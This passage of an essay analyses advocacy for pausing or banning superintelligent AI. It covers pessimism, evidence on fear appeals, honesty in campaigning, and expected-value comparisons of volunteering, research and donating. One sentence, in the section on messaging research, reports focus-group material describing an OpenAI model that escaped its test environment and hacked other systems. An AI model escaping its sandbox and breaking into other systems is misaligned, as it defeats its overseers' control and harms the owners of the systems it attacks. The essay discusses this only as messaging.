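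Ladish agreed that nobody should bet on a clever scheme just because it would be comforting. But he thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts will probably fail. Unlike someone making that bet, a person doing this still knows how unlikely success is. For example, someone can help draft a treaty without believing that China will sign it.

Commenters raised the harder problem that nobody knows every way humanity might survive, whereas Magic players know which cards are in their deck. Suppose a campaigner thinks only her plan can work, and that it has a 1% chance. In fact, other people's efforts have a combined 3% chance, which her plan would cut to 1.5% by turning governments against the whole field. She believes she is raising the chance of survival from zero to 1%, but she is lowering it from 3% to 2.5%. Another commenter expected that if a hundred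 people each pursued what they saw as humanity's best chance, they would often work against one another.

A campaign for delay is less vulnerable to this mistake than most plans, because extra time can help other people's efforts too. It isn't immune, and one commenter chose buying time as an example of an out that could tempt people into harmful schemes. But advocates of delay don't need to pretend that humanity will survive, since the extra time is valuable even if it doesn't.

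### From dignity to a ban

Yudkowsky has since put more of his effort into politics. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for governments to be willing, as a last resort, to attack a data centre that broke an international ban. MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an immediate halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose publisher says humanity can still leave the path to extinction.

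The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that everyone will die if any group builds superintelligence with methods remotely like today's. This is pessimism about what superintelligence would do, which is separate from pessimism about whether someone will build it. The total risk is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. If a campaign lowers the chance of building it from 95% to 90%, the total risk falls by five percentage points in the estimate of someone certain that superintelligence would be fatal, but by only half a point in the estimate of someone who puts that danger at 10%. Despair about the technical problem therefore strengthens the case for a ban, provided that a ban is possible.

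Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a ban would be easy. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they say that a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement, and that world leaders may never come to believe in the danger. But Yudkowsky and Soares think stopping is not unrealistic if leaders do believe in it. In 2022, Yudkowsky had written that getting people to listen was not the main problem.

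Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have become more hopeful about AI itself. In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he still described the world as approaching its end if nothing changes. He also insisted on separating what is true from what is useful to believe. Nine months later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and asked for everyone's help.

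Critics are more pessimistic about action. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* lists some of the book's demands, including making AI research a crime and forbidding anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight. One online reader who took the danger seriously thought a treaty could never achieve the book's aims, and suggested that a more realistic view of politics might have led to the title "Everyone's Going to Die". Broader bans are harder to win, so the people with the strongest reason to want a ban also need the kind least likely to pass.

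Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true if nobody learns anything during the slowdown. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, even that kind of slowdown would give people longer to live and campaigners more time to win a ban.

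### Why did people resigned to disaster hesitate over a pause?

Holly Elmore, who went on to run PauseAI US, had feared for years that AI would kill everyone. She couldn't do technical research, so she worked in animal welfare to improve the worlds in which that didn't happen. In 2023, when the public and governments began to seem willing to listen to calls for a pause, she left her job to campaign for one. Some of the people who had been reconciling themselves to dying with dignity a year earlier were reluctant to support it. This puzzled her, because she couldn't see what they were trying to preserve if they thought everyone was going to die.

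Some of them gave answers that suggest an attachment to the benefits of AI. They told her that every day of waiting put more galaxies permanently out of reach, or that a successful pause might mean nobody ever built AGI. In the discussion that followed, one person added that people alive today could lose their only chance of a much longer life if AI were delayed.

These worries make little sense for someone who is truly resigned. If the risk of disaster is 99%, people have only a 1% chance of reaching the galaxies or the longer lives, so a day's delay puts little at risk. The fear of a permanent ban makes more sense for someone who cares about future generations. But that is an objection to a permanent pause, and Elmore thought it very unlikely that humanity would never build AGI. People who gave these answers may have been less sure of disaster than they sounded.

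Others doubted that a pause was feasible. They pointed to the money at stake, open-source developers who would carry on regardless, and the difficulty of getting nuclear powers to cooperate. Elmore remembered that hardly anyone had discussed regulation after "Death with Dignity", and that she had accepted that regulation was politically unthinkable.

Doubts about feasibility can explain why someone would work on something else, but not why they would object to a pause. If a pause is hopeless, the campaign for one wastes Elmore's time and does little other harm. Political support has also grown since 2023. Miotti reports that a British MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta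 Chief Warns* (2026), Representative Yassamin Ansari calls for both a pause and a ban. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, but someone who held back in 2023 only because no politician would support the idea should now be more willing to help.

A dislike of politics explains the opposition better. One respondent distrusted hastily written rules that give governments wide discretion, and admitted to rather hating the kind of policy that ordinary people like. Others feared that protesters would look like extremists and discredit everyone who worried about AI. Another suggested that people had found it easy to support an ideal pause while it was impossible, but began to imagine the government that would run it once a real one seemed conceivable.

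One critic feared that regulation could lead to permanent totalitarianism, and put the risk from misaligned AI nearer 5% than 95%. Whether that fear justifies opposing a pause depends on how high the AI risk is. Suppose a pause would remove a tenth of the AI risk but add one percentage point of risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two disasters are equally bad. If the AI risk is 5%, the pause removes only half a point and does more harm than good. If it is 95%, the pause removes 9.5 points, which far outweighs the point it adds. Another respondent was pessimistic about survival but thought bad policy could still make disaster ten points more likely, which is possible only if the risk is currently 90% or lower.

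The puzzle may also come partly from treating different people as one group. The first person to reply suggested that many opponents of a pause had always thought the predictions of doom were wrong, but hadn't bothered to argue until those predictions began to influence policy. But Elmore said that the people resigned to disaster and the people reluctant to support a pause were sometimes the same. Nobody counted how often, and the people who answered her were self-selected, so the discussion is better evidence of what the reasons were than of how common each was.

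### Is survival worth less in a dangerous world?

Pessimism about the outcome can also weaken the case for action, even if action works. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if the risk of extinction is high in every century, reducing it may be less important than if it were low, because people who avoid extinction now will probably not avoid it for long. People usually assume the opposite, that higher risks are more important to reduce.

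Suppose each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of dying out in each one. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and if *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f*·*r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The total gain is therefore

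*f*·*r* × *v*/*r* = *f*·*v*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2% a century and only six months when it is 20%.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one doesn't help the pessimist much. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time that has passed, removing a tenth of the risk is worth half the present century's value when the risk is 20%, and 50 times that century's value when the risk is 0.2%.

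The result changes if the danger soon passes. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend, and so has good reason to spend heavily on surviving it. The other will be safe only after a year, will almost certainly die first, and would do better to enjoy the time left. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. The same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

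Many people who fear AI think the danger will pass. EA Forum's *Time of perils* cites Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, economic growth or settlements on other planets would make humanity safe quickly enough. But he sets aside the possibility that AI would make humanity safe, for instance by helping a single authority to control other risks. This is a large gap when the danger in question is the AI transition. He has acknowledged in online discussion that, on many assumptions, even a small chance of lasting safety would restore the enormous value of reducing risk now.

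A campaigner's reason for seeking delay depends partly on how dangerous the world will be after the transition. Suppose the risk stays at 20% every century, and a delay adds one safe year before the danger begins without reducing it. That delay is worth one year of human existence, the same as cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19.8%. If the risk instead falls to 0.1% per century after this century, the delay is still worth one year, but the same cut in risk is worth about 200. Someone who expects lasting safety after the transition should therefore care much more about delay that reduces the risk, while someone who expects endless danger has relatively more reason to value the extra time for its own sake.

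Continuing danger also strengthens the case for pure postponement for people alive today, because it shortens the lives they could hope for after a good transition. If every later century carried a 20% risk of extinction, Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years would fall to about 340, and the break-even *p* at the actual death rate would fall from 91% to about 61%.

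## Should an advocate tell people that disaster is likely?

An advocate who expects disaster still needs volunteers, and volunteers usually want to know whether their work could succeed. Some may quit if she tells them that humanity will probably lose, but hiding her pessimism would mislead people who are deciding how to spend years of their lives.

The conflict is mild for an advocate who thinks superhuman AI would be deadly but that governments could stop it, because she can say both, and the second is encouraging. It is much harder for an advocate who also doubts that campaigning will work.

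### When does a warning give people a reason to act?

Three weeks after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", an optimist complained in *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* that such pessimism was unproductive. The writer could accept a 25% chance of doom for the sake of argument but couldn't feel alarm, the missing mood of the title, and so relied on other people to be alarmed enough to solve the problem. The writer argued that people are tired of crises and will attend only to one that is plausible, serious and avoidable, and concluded that advocates should give the impression that the probability of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do.

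This may accurately describe how tired people respond to bad news, although the essay offers no evidence for it. But it doesn't work as a test of whether action is worthwhile. Action that cuts the risk from 100% to 96% misses the second threshold but saves about 330 million people in expectation. A risk that stays at 50% whatever anyone does passes both thresholds, even though action achieves nothing.

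The second threshold also depends on whether "action" means governments signing a treaty or people campaigning for one. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk from 99% to 40%, but a campaign has only a 5% chance of winning one. The risk is 40% if governments sign and about 96% if people campaign. An advocate can truthfully say that disaster is very likely, that a treaty would greatly reduce the danger, and that the campaign will probably fail but still lowers the risk by about three percentage points. Telling listeners only that we are doomed, or only that we can fix this, would leave out something they need to know.

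The essay switches between advice about what to believe and advice about what to say. Its writer wants pessimists to be truthful and not to exaggerate their pessimism, which is sound advice for anyone. But the writer also wants them to manage the impression they give, and has no suggestion for people who sincerely put the risk above 95% even with action. The writer suspects that pessimists talked themselves into rejecting every proposed solution to convince optimists that the danger was real. One commenter replied that they had examined the proposals hoping to find good ones, but found only ones that looked good at first.

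Another commenter pointed out that pessimism helps people choose what to do. If the problem is five times as hard as they hope, trying many approaches at once may work. If it is 100,000 times as hard, they have to drop weak approaches quickly, and telling a researcher that an idea is hopeless can save years of work. The commenter also warned that people who adjust what they say for public relations may end up changing what they think. The essay's writer largely agreed.

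The essay is more persuasive about solutions outside a pessimist's own field. It argues that people with no interest in regulation should not casually tell others that regulation is hopeless. Elmore's experience showed that this judgement can become outdated within a year.

### Does fear persuade people?

Psychologists call a message that frightens people in order to change their behaviour a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards the recommended attitude or behaviour than people who saw a milder message or none. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the fear appeal would be more persuaded about 58% of the time.

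Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they told people that they could follow the advice or that following it would work, and 0.21 when they did neither. Even without this reassurance, fear appeals did not backfire on average. But in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. An advocate who has already explained that AI might kill everyone probably gains little by describing it more vividly.

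Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to separate the two kinds of reassurance. Messages had an average effect of 0.35 if they said that the recommended action works and 0.18 if they didn't mention whether it does. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no clear difference, though only one of the experiments varied that reassurance alone.

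An advocate who admits that a campaign may fail probably doesn't ruin her warning, but she gives up the extra persuasion that comes from promising success. In one experiment, people read a frightening message about HIV with one of two true statements, either that condoms prevent infection or that infection is possible even with a condom. According to the figures that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the message strengthened people's intentions by 0.76 standard deviations when it came with the first statement and weakened them by 0.19 when it came with the second, though each figure rests on only 30 people. Across the 17 comparisons in which a message cast doubt on its own advice, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.23, not clearly different from saying nothing.

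These results apply only partly to activism. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health, where people who follow the advice usually protect themselves. Nobody can protect themselves from superhuman AI by writing to a legislator, so an advocate can't honestly promise that it will keep them safe. In the 11 comparisons about the environment, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions as for repeated ones, so a frightening message may work better for collecting signatures than for keeping volunteers for years.

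### What did gloomy messages do for the climate?

Like AI campaigners, climate campaigners ask people to help with a problem that nobody can solve alone. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad. A control group read a passage of literature. Participants then answered questions about the climate, and could have real trees planted by doing a tedious search through pages of numbers.

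| What the researchers measured | Effect of the gloomy message | Most effective approach |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share climate information online | Up by 12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people who doubted climate change | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation (up by 2.6%) |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None did better than the control text |

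The same message made people more willing to spread the word and less willing to do tedious work to get trees planted. Impatience may partly explain the fall in tree planting, because the exercises that reduced it also took the longest. Some exercises still reduced tree planting after the researchers adjusted for time.

A message about effective collective action did better with doubters, strengthening belief in climate change even among people who started with little of it. It also raised support for climate policy among people with moderate or fairly strong belief. This is modest evidence for telling people what they can achieve together. But the message didn't increase tree planting either, and the researchers didn't measure whether anybody joined a campaign.

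An advocate can both worry people and give them hope. *A new hope or phantom menace* (Baum, 2025) found that both emotions were associated with support for technologies to counter climate change. The study can't show that the emotions caused the support, since people who like a technology may become more hopeful because it exists.

Some of these findings may not carry over to AI. Average belief in climate change in the 63 countries was about 86 out of 100, and the gloomy message seemed to reduce policy support only among people whose belief was below about 65. If more people doubt that AI could cause extinction than doubt climate change, a gloomy message about AI may reduce support among more of its audience. Climate campaigners can also point to past disasters and working solar panels, while AI campaigners have to describe human extinction, which has never happened, and a ban on superintelligence,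 which no government has enforced.

The AI campaigner's task may be easier in one respect, because she can offer people an extra year of life without claiming that humanity will survive. None of these experiments tested such a message.

Advocates should also be wary of their instincts about what motivates people. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results of the climate experiment. Neither group predicted the effects on tree planting accurately, or did better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

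### How do people respond to warnings about AI?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, held at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

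This suggests that newcomers can hear a very grim argument without rejecting it. But people who go to an event about extinction are unusual, and 93% of these attendees already thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The surveys also measured only opinions, and according to the Missing Mood argument, people could become more convinced of the danger and still do nothing.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations,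 which gives them practical experience but also a stake in the answer.

A policy advocate, describing similar research in an online discussion, said that messages about extinction had resonated least. Reading about AI in warfare made people more concerned about extinction than reading about extinction did, perhaps because they could see how the harm would happen. Anger predicted action, while anxiety and fatalism did not, though people already inclined to act may simply be angrier. The advocate acknowledged a professional interest in the subject.

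In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that advocates start with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describe how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finish with future catastrophes. This order won support for safety guardrails from both conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups are small, though, and someone who approves of guardrails may still oppose a long pause.

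Wording may matter less than reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one AI safety organisation's own YouTube videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million. A better message that reached a two-hundredth of the audience would have to be 200 times as effective per viewer to have the same total effect. Views are a poor measure of how many people act, however.

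### How much can an advocate leave out?

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares argues that more people should say what they believe about AI, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously when an advocate treats it as obvious and serious, and that they will see her fear as shameful if she treats it that way. He suspects that many people feel uncomfortable saying something radical and mistake that discomfort for evidence that listeners would react badly.

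That is a real mistake, and the Harvard survey gives him some support. But Soares relies largely on how conversations have gone, and people who agree to talk with him may already be unusually open to his view. Confidence can also make a false claim persuasive, so an advocate still needs good reasons for the claim.

Advocates who exaggerate can harm the people they persuade. Suppose someone could either give to a malaria charity for 40 years, saving about 12,000 years of life, or spend a career campaigning. If the career has a 1 in 7 million chance of winning a year's delay, it is worth about 1,200 years of life. An advocate who claims that the chance is 1 in 70,000 makes the career look worth almost 120,000 years, and may persuade the person to choose it and do a tenth as much good as they would have done by giving.

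Exaggerating the danger can mislead people too. Someone who hopes for 1,400 years of life benefits from pure postponement only if the risk of disaster is above 91%. If an advocate believes the risk is 50% but says 95%, she is recruiting that person to support a delay that, by her own estimate, would shorten their expected life. If she believes 95% but says 50%, she is discouraging them from supporting a delay that she believes would lengthen it.

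An advocate doesn't have to open every leaflet with a probability of extinction. She can start with children's safety because her audience cares about it, provided that she cares about it too and doesn't conceal what else she wants. She acts wrongly if people would withdraw their support on learning her real aim, or if she avoids a direct question about the campaign's chances. She also has a practical reason to mention the larger danger, because people who join only to protect jobs may be satisfied with a law that does that and leaves the race to superintelligence untouched.

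### Can someone act without expecting to win?

An advocate who admits the odds are long will need some volunteers who can work without expecting success. The philosopher Mara van der Lugt defends acting without that expectation in a book about hope and activism.

Van der Lugt (2025) argues in *Hopeful Pessimism* that people should avoid fatalism, but that pessimism is compatible with courage and hope. She asks people to strive for change while expecting nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they did what morality required. Rochelle (2025), in *Espérer à l’ère de la crise climatique*, describes this as an alternative to resignation, blind panic and false hope.

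New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness* gives van der Lugt's example of Greta Thunberg, who told an audience at Davos that she didn't want their hope, and kept campaigning. A climate activist in an online discussion about AI said from experience that optimism was neither necessary nor even helpful for the kind of hope that drives people to act. These examples show that pessimists can be effective activists, but not how many other pessimists gave up, because those people are harder to notice.

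First Things' *Hope Without God?* compares van der Lugt's pessimists to card players who expect to lose but don't always fold. Expected value can partly explain why a player who expects to lose might still care about her chances. If she has a 10% chance of winning a £20 pot, she should pay £1 to stay in, because her expected winnings are £2.

A person who expected nothing from her efforts would have no way to choose between them. Nefsky's idea of helping without making a difference has the same problem. Van der Lugt's attitude is more useful after the choice, when it can help someone keep going through failures she knew were likely. It is also a lot to ask of strangers, since fear appeals work better when people are told that action will succeed.

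### What does pessimism do to the advocates?

People who believe that everyone may soon die can find it hard to work at all. One reader of "Death with Dignity" said that it had brought them to tears, and guessed that the subject badly hurts 10% to 40% of AI researchers, though nobody in the discussion had measured this. The climate activist said that some members of their movement had become too depressed to act, and that this had become one of the main threats to the movement. Organisers responded with training and events, and asked members which work gave them energy and what they would have to change to continue for another decade. The activist thought burnout had fallen as a result.

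Despair can also make reckless schemes look attractive. Another reader proposed reviving plans that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Someone replied that such plans would probably damage the reputation of people doing useful work and still leave everyone dead. An advocate who tells frightened people that almost nothing can save them should consider that a few may decide any action is justified.

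Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks that many people mistake constant urgency for seriousness. They refuse to live normally while the danger lasts, as if their distress were holding it back. Some are impatient with protests, which take years of cooperation to grow, and imagine instead that one viral video will change everyone's mind. Others repeat that they only have to keep going for three years, because by then they will have won or died, and a few are so exhausted that dying has begun to seem like a relief. Elmore wants campaigners to enjoy their lives, prepare for a long effort, and accept that they may lose. Her own strategy looks three to six years ahead and should bring some benefits along the way.

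One person asked whether this meant abandoning the scenarios in which AI arrives soonest. Another replied by asking whether the people in a hurry were really working on those scenarios, or just panicking and rejecting useful work because it would take too long. That is a fair reply to people who are panicking, but it doesn't answer someone who has found a useful short project. If the transition comes in 2027, most of a six-year plan will be wasted.

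Suppose one campaigner works 70 hours a week for 18 months and then burns out, while another works 40 hours a week until the transition. At 50 weeks a year, the first works 5,250 hours. The second works 4,000 if the transition comes in two years and 20,000 if it comes in ten. If every hour is equally useful, the first schedule is better only for someone more than 92% sure that the transition will come in two years rather than ten. Hours worked before an early transition may be more useful, but at a 40% chance of one, they would have to be about 18 times as useful for the first schedule to be better.

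Expecting the transition soon is a better reason to change projects than to work until exhaustion. Someone who expects it in two years could help with a bill that legislators will vote on this session, and leave a ten-year plan for building a movement to someone who expects to have that long.

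## How should a person decide whether to work on AI risk?

A person deciding whether to work on AI risk has to weigh the value of a delay, the chance that their effort causes one, the harm it might do, and whatever else they could do with the same time or money. Let *G* be what a year's delay is worth to the average person, in years of life. The effort raises the chance of winning that year by *q*, and raises the chance of a backfire that brings the transition a year closer by *h*. If the best other use of the time or money would add *A* years of life, the effort is the better choice when

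8.2 billion × (*q* − *h*) × *G* > *A*

Errors in some of these inputs only make the answer too large or too small, but others can turn a good action into a harmful one:

| Input | What a different value can change |
|---|---|
| Number of people alive, length of a short delay | Only the size of the benefit |
| Chance of success (*q*) | Only the size, if a backfire is very unlikely |
| Chance of a backfire (*h*) | The sign, once it exceeds *q* |
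| Risk of disaster, length of life after a good transition, speed of safety progress | The size or the sign of *G* |
| Best other use (*A*) | Which option is better, but not whether the effort does good |

*G* changes sign easily. At a 50% risk of disaster, a one-year delay that leaves the risk unchanged gains the average person about nine months if survivors live another 60 years, but loses them 4.3 years if survivors live another 1,400. If survivors live another 1,400 years and the risk falls by one percentage point during the delay, the average person gains 9.7 years.

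Suppose a volunteer, a graduate choosing a career and a donor all expect the transition in five years, with a 50% risk that it kills everyone. They also assume that survivors would live another 60 years and that a delay wouldn't make the transition any safer. Under these assumptions, a year's delay is worth about 6.3 billion years of life.

### A few hours a month

The volunteer could give four hours a month to protests and letters, or she could work those 48 hours a year at $20 an hour and give the $960 to charity. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life through programmes such as malaria nets and vitamin A supplements at between $3,500 and $5,500. At $4,500 per life, her $960 saves about 0.21 lives. She expects a child saved now to live for five years and then have an even chance of living 60 more. That averages 35 years, so by her estimate the donation adds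 about 7.5 years of life.

Campaigning is therefore better if a year of it has more than about a 1 in 850 million chance of winning a year's delay. If she has to campaign for five years to have any effect, the threshold is 1 in 170 million.

If a person thinks there is a 10% chance that a campaign can win at all, and that the number of volunteers it needs is equally likely to be any number up to a million, her chance of making the difference is 1 in 10 million. That is about 17 times the chance needed to justify five years of volunteering. Volunteering stops being worthwhile only if she is more than about 99.4% sure that no campaign can work. If she would otherwise spend the hours watching television, a smaller chance of making the difference is enough, as long as her work is even less likely to backfire.

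One PauseAI organiser argued online in 2024 that because the protests were so small, one more person turning up for a couple of hours every few months made a very large difference. That is right if a protest's effect grows with the logarithm of its size, because adding someone to a crowd of 25 then does about 12 times as much as adding someone to a crowd of 300. But if nobody in power notices a protest of fewer than 10,000, the 26th person's attendance matters only if it helps the movement to grow.

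The organiser mainly hoped that small protests would grow, and took America's sugar lobby as a model. A politician who once teased a sugar lobbyist got calls for five weeks from people in his district who made pumps or boxes for the industry. Those callers had jobs to lose, though, and the threat of losing a job is easier to feel than a risk of extinction. Holly Elmore also expects small protests to grow. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she says that her first protest, outside Meta's offices, drew 25 people, and that everything she has organised started small. She thinks movements that look spontaneous usually had a network in place beforehand.

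A volunteer who refuses to march with people she disagrees with will be limited to small marches. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that several protesters at the London march in February 2026 complained that people mostly use AI for frivolous things, and that a musician there wanted licences for AI's legitimate uses. The organiser thought campaigners had to welcome such people. A critic replied that environmentalists had harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power, and that any movement that doesn't understand its problem can do the same.

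Letters avoid some of this difficulty because the writer chooses the message. *Talking to Congress* concludes that constituents can influence legislators if they do it the right way. A personal letter to an undecided legislator with a small constituency seems to have the best chance, while form emails may do more harm than good.

### Research or advocacy?

The graduate has a better alternative than the volunteer, so advocacy has to achieve more. In the logarithmic model of the field, with 1,100 people already in it, one more safety researcher averts about 16 microdooms. That saves about 131,000 people in expectation, or 7.9 million years of life if each lives another 60 years. A career in advocacy matches it if it has about a 1 in 800 chance of winning a year's delay. Other beliefs move that threshold a long way:

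| Years of life after a good transition | Fall in the danger during a year's delay | Chance of winning the year at which advocacy matches research |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 1 in 800 |
| 60 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1,400 | 1 point | 1 in 430 |
| 1,400 | 0.2 points | None: delay does harm |
| 1,400 | 35 points | 1 in 22,000 |

The 35 points are the AI Futures Project's estimate for a well-timed government cap on risk, which Gan modelled as a 12-month pause.

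An estimate from ControlAI, a group that lobbies for an international ban on superintelligence, helps in judging whether one advocate could have a chance as high as 1 in 800. *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* puts the chance of a ban in the next few years at about 10% if the group has $50 million a year. If that money paid for 250 staff, each one's equal share would be a 1 in 2,500 chance of a ban. If the ban lasted ten years, that share would be worth roughly a 1 in 250 chance of a one-year delay, which beats research wherever delay does good. If the true chance of a ban is a tenth of ControlAI's estimate, advocacy beats research only in the 35-point case.

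A new recruit's contribution may also differ from an equal share. ControlAI reported that about one staff member had personally briefed 18 members of Congress in five months, and a reader asked how many meetings the third, fourth and fifth staff members would get. The estimate of 16 microdooms is no more certain, because it depends on a guess about how much the whole field could achieve.

In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, Michael Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work for Rethink Priorities and identified 77 organisations in them. He concluded that advocacy and communication to get policies adopted were neglected, and that the benefits of research depend on what governments do. Advocates who want protective delay also depend on researchers.

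Personal fit could matter more than any of this. If a tenth of researchers do 90% of the good, someone in that tenth averts nine times the average and someone outside it about a ninth. On the graduate's starting beliefs, an excellent researcher should switch to advocacy only if it offered at least about a 1 in 90 chance, while a mediocre one should switch for 1 in 7,200. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer who worked in IT automation felt unsuited to advocacy in temperament and skill, but did it anyway because so few others would. Another participant suggested that someone else advise PauseAI's British branch and apologised for not doing more, saying they didn't mix well with most people and would stay with technical research. Both may have chosen correctly, since the second would have had less time for research and would probably have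 been a worse campaigner.

### A health charity or a campaign?

The donor can compare a campaign's budget with a published cost per life saved. If ControlAI's "next few years" means three, its plan costs $150 million. At $4,500 a life, the same money would save about 33,000 children. Given the donor's beliefs, those children would live about 1.2 million years in total. The campaign does more good than saving them if the $150 million has better than a 1 in 5,400 chance of winning a one-year delay. A $1,000 gift to the campaign would need better than about a 1 in 810 million chance of winning that delay.

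The cost of saving a life hardly affects this. At $3,500 the campaign needs a 1 in 4,200 chance, and at $5,500 it needs 1 in 6,600. The donor's beliefs about AI matter more:

| Risk of disaster | Years of life after a good transition | Fall in the danger during a year's delay | Chance the $150 million needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | None | 1 in 5,400 |
| 90% | 60 | None | 1 in 21,000 |
| 50% | 1,400 | 1 percentage point | 1 in 3,400 |
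| 50% | 1,400 | None | None: delay does harm |

Pessimism about the outcome lowers the threshold mainly by making the health charity look worse. A donor who thinks AI will probably kill everyone in five years must also think a child saved from malaria will probably die then.

ControlAI's estimate of 10% is about 540 times the donor's threshold, so the group could be far too optimistic and still be the better choice. One reader thought ControlAI had enormously overestimated its chances and asked whether it had any record of successful forecasts. Another objected that convincing governments of AI's power could start a military race. If the real chance of a year's delay were 1%, and the chance of a race that brought the transition a year closer were 2%, the campaign's expected result would be a loss of 63 million years of life. ControlAI replied that democracies spread decisions across many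 people, which should make them more cautious than the founders of AI companies. A donor who isn't convinced by that reply shouldn't give, however low the threshold is.

The first $50 million also achieves more per dollar than later money would. ControlAI thinks $500 million a year would raise its chances to about 30%, so the additional $450 million would add 20 percentage points, less than a quarter as much per dollar as the first $50 million. Health charities also face diminishing returns. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion in July, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). That may use up some of the cheapest ways to save a life, and if saving the next life costs $9,000, the campaign needs only half the chance of success.

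GiveWell (2017) warns against relying on cost-effectiveness estimates alone, and also considers a group's track record and the strength of the evidence. A donor who follows that advice will lean towards malaria nets, because many good studies show that nets work and no good study shows that campaigning delays AI.

In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens wrote that AI was his most likely cause of death and that he did not want to die. A year later he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He put the risk of disaster at around 50%. He didn't expect a pause to happen, but he didn't expect other safety regulations or alignment research to prevent extinction either, so he backed the plan he thought least bad. His review of protest studies had made him more confident in large peaceful demonstrations, though he had found no good evidence on small ones. He also liked the group's lobbyist,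 who talked openly about extinction, and its letter-writing campaigns, which he thought nobody else was running.

This is a sensible way to choose between AI charities, but it doesn't show that the least bad plan is better than malaria nets. That would require the plan's chance of success to exceed the donor's threshold. Dickens has since become gloomier about what a pause would achieve. He predicted in the title of a September 2026 post in *Philosophical Multicore* that people will end a pause too early and everyone will die. If so, a pause would only postpone the deaths, which is still worthwhile given the donor's beliefs, but not for someone hoping for 1,400 years at even odds.

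### Should people find out more before they act?

Magnus Vinding, in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, thinks altruists act too soon. He is writing about altruism in general, not AI, and argues that an action that looks good can turn out to be harmful after one more layer of considerations. He also argues that people are biased towards visible action because it shows others that they care. He suggests that someone with a 40-year career spend a year each studying their values, causes and ways to help, which is less than a tenth of their working life.

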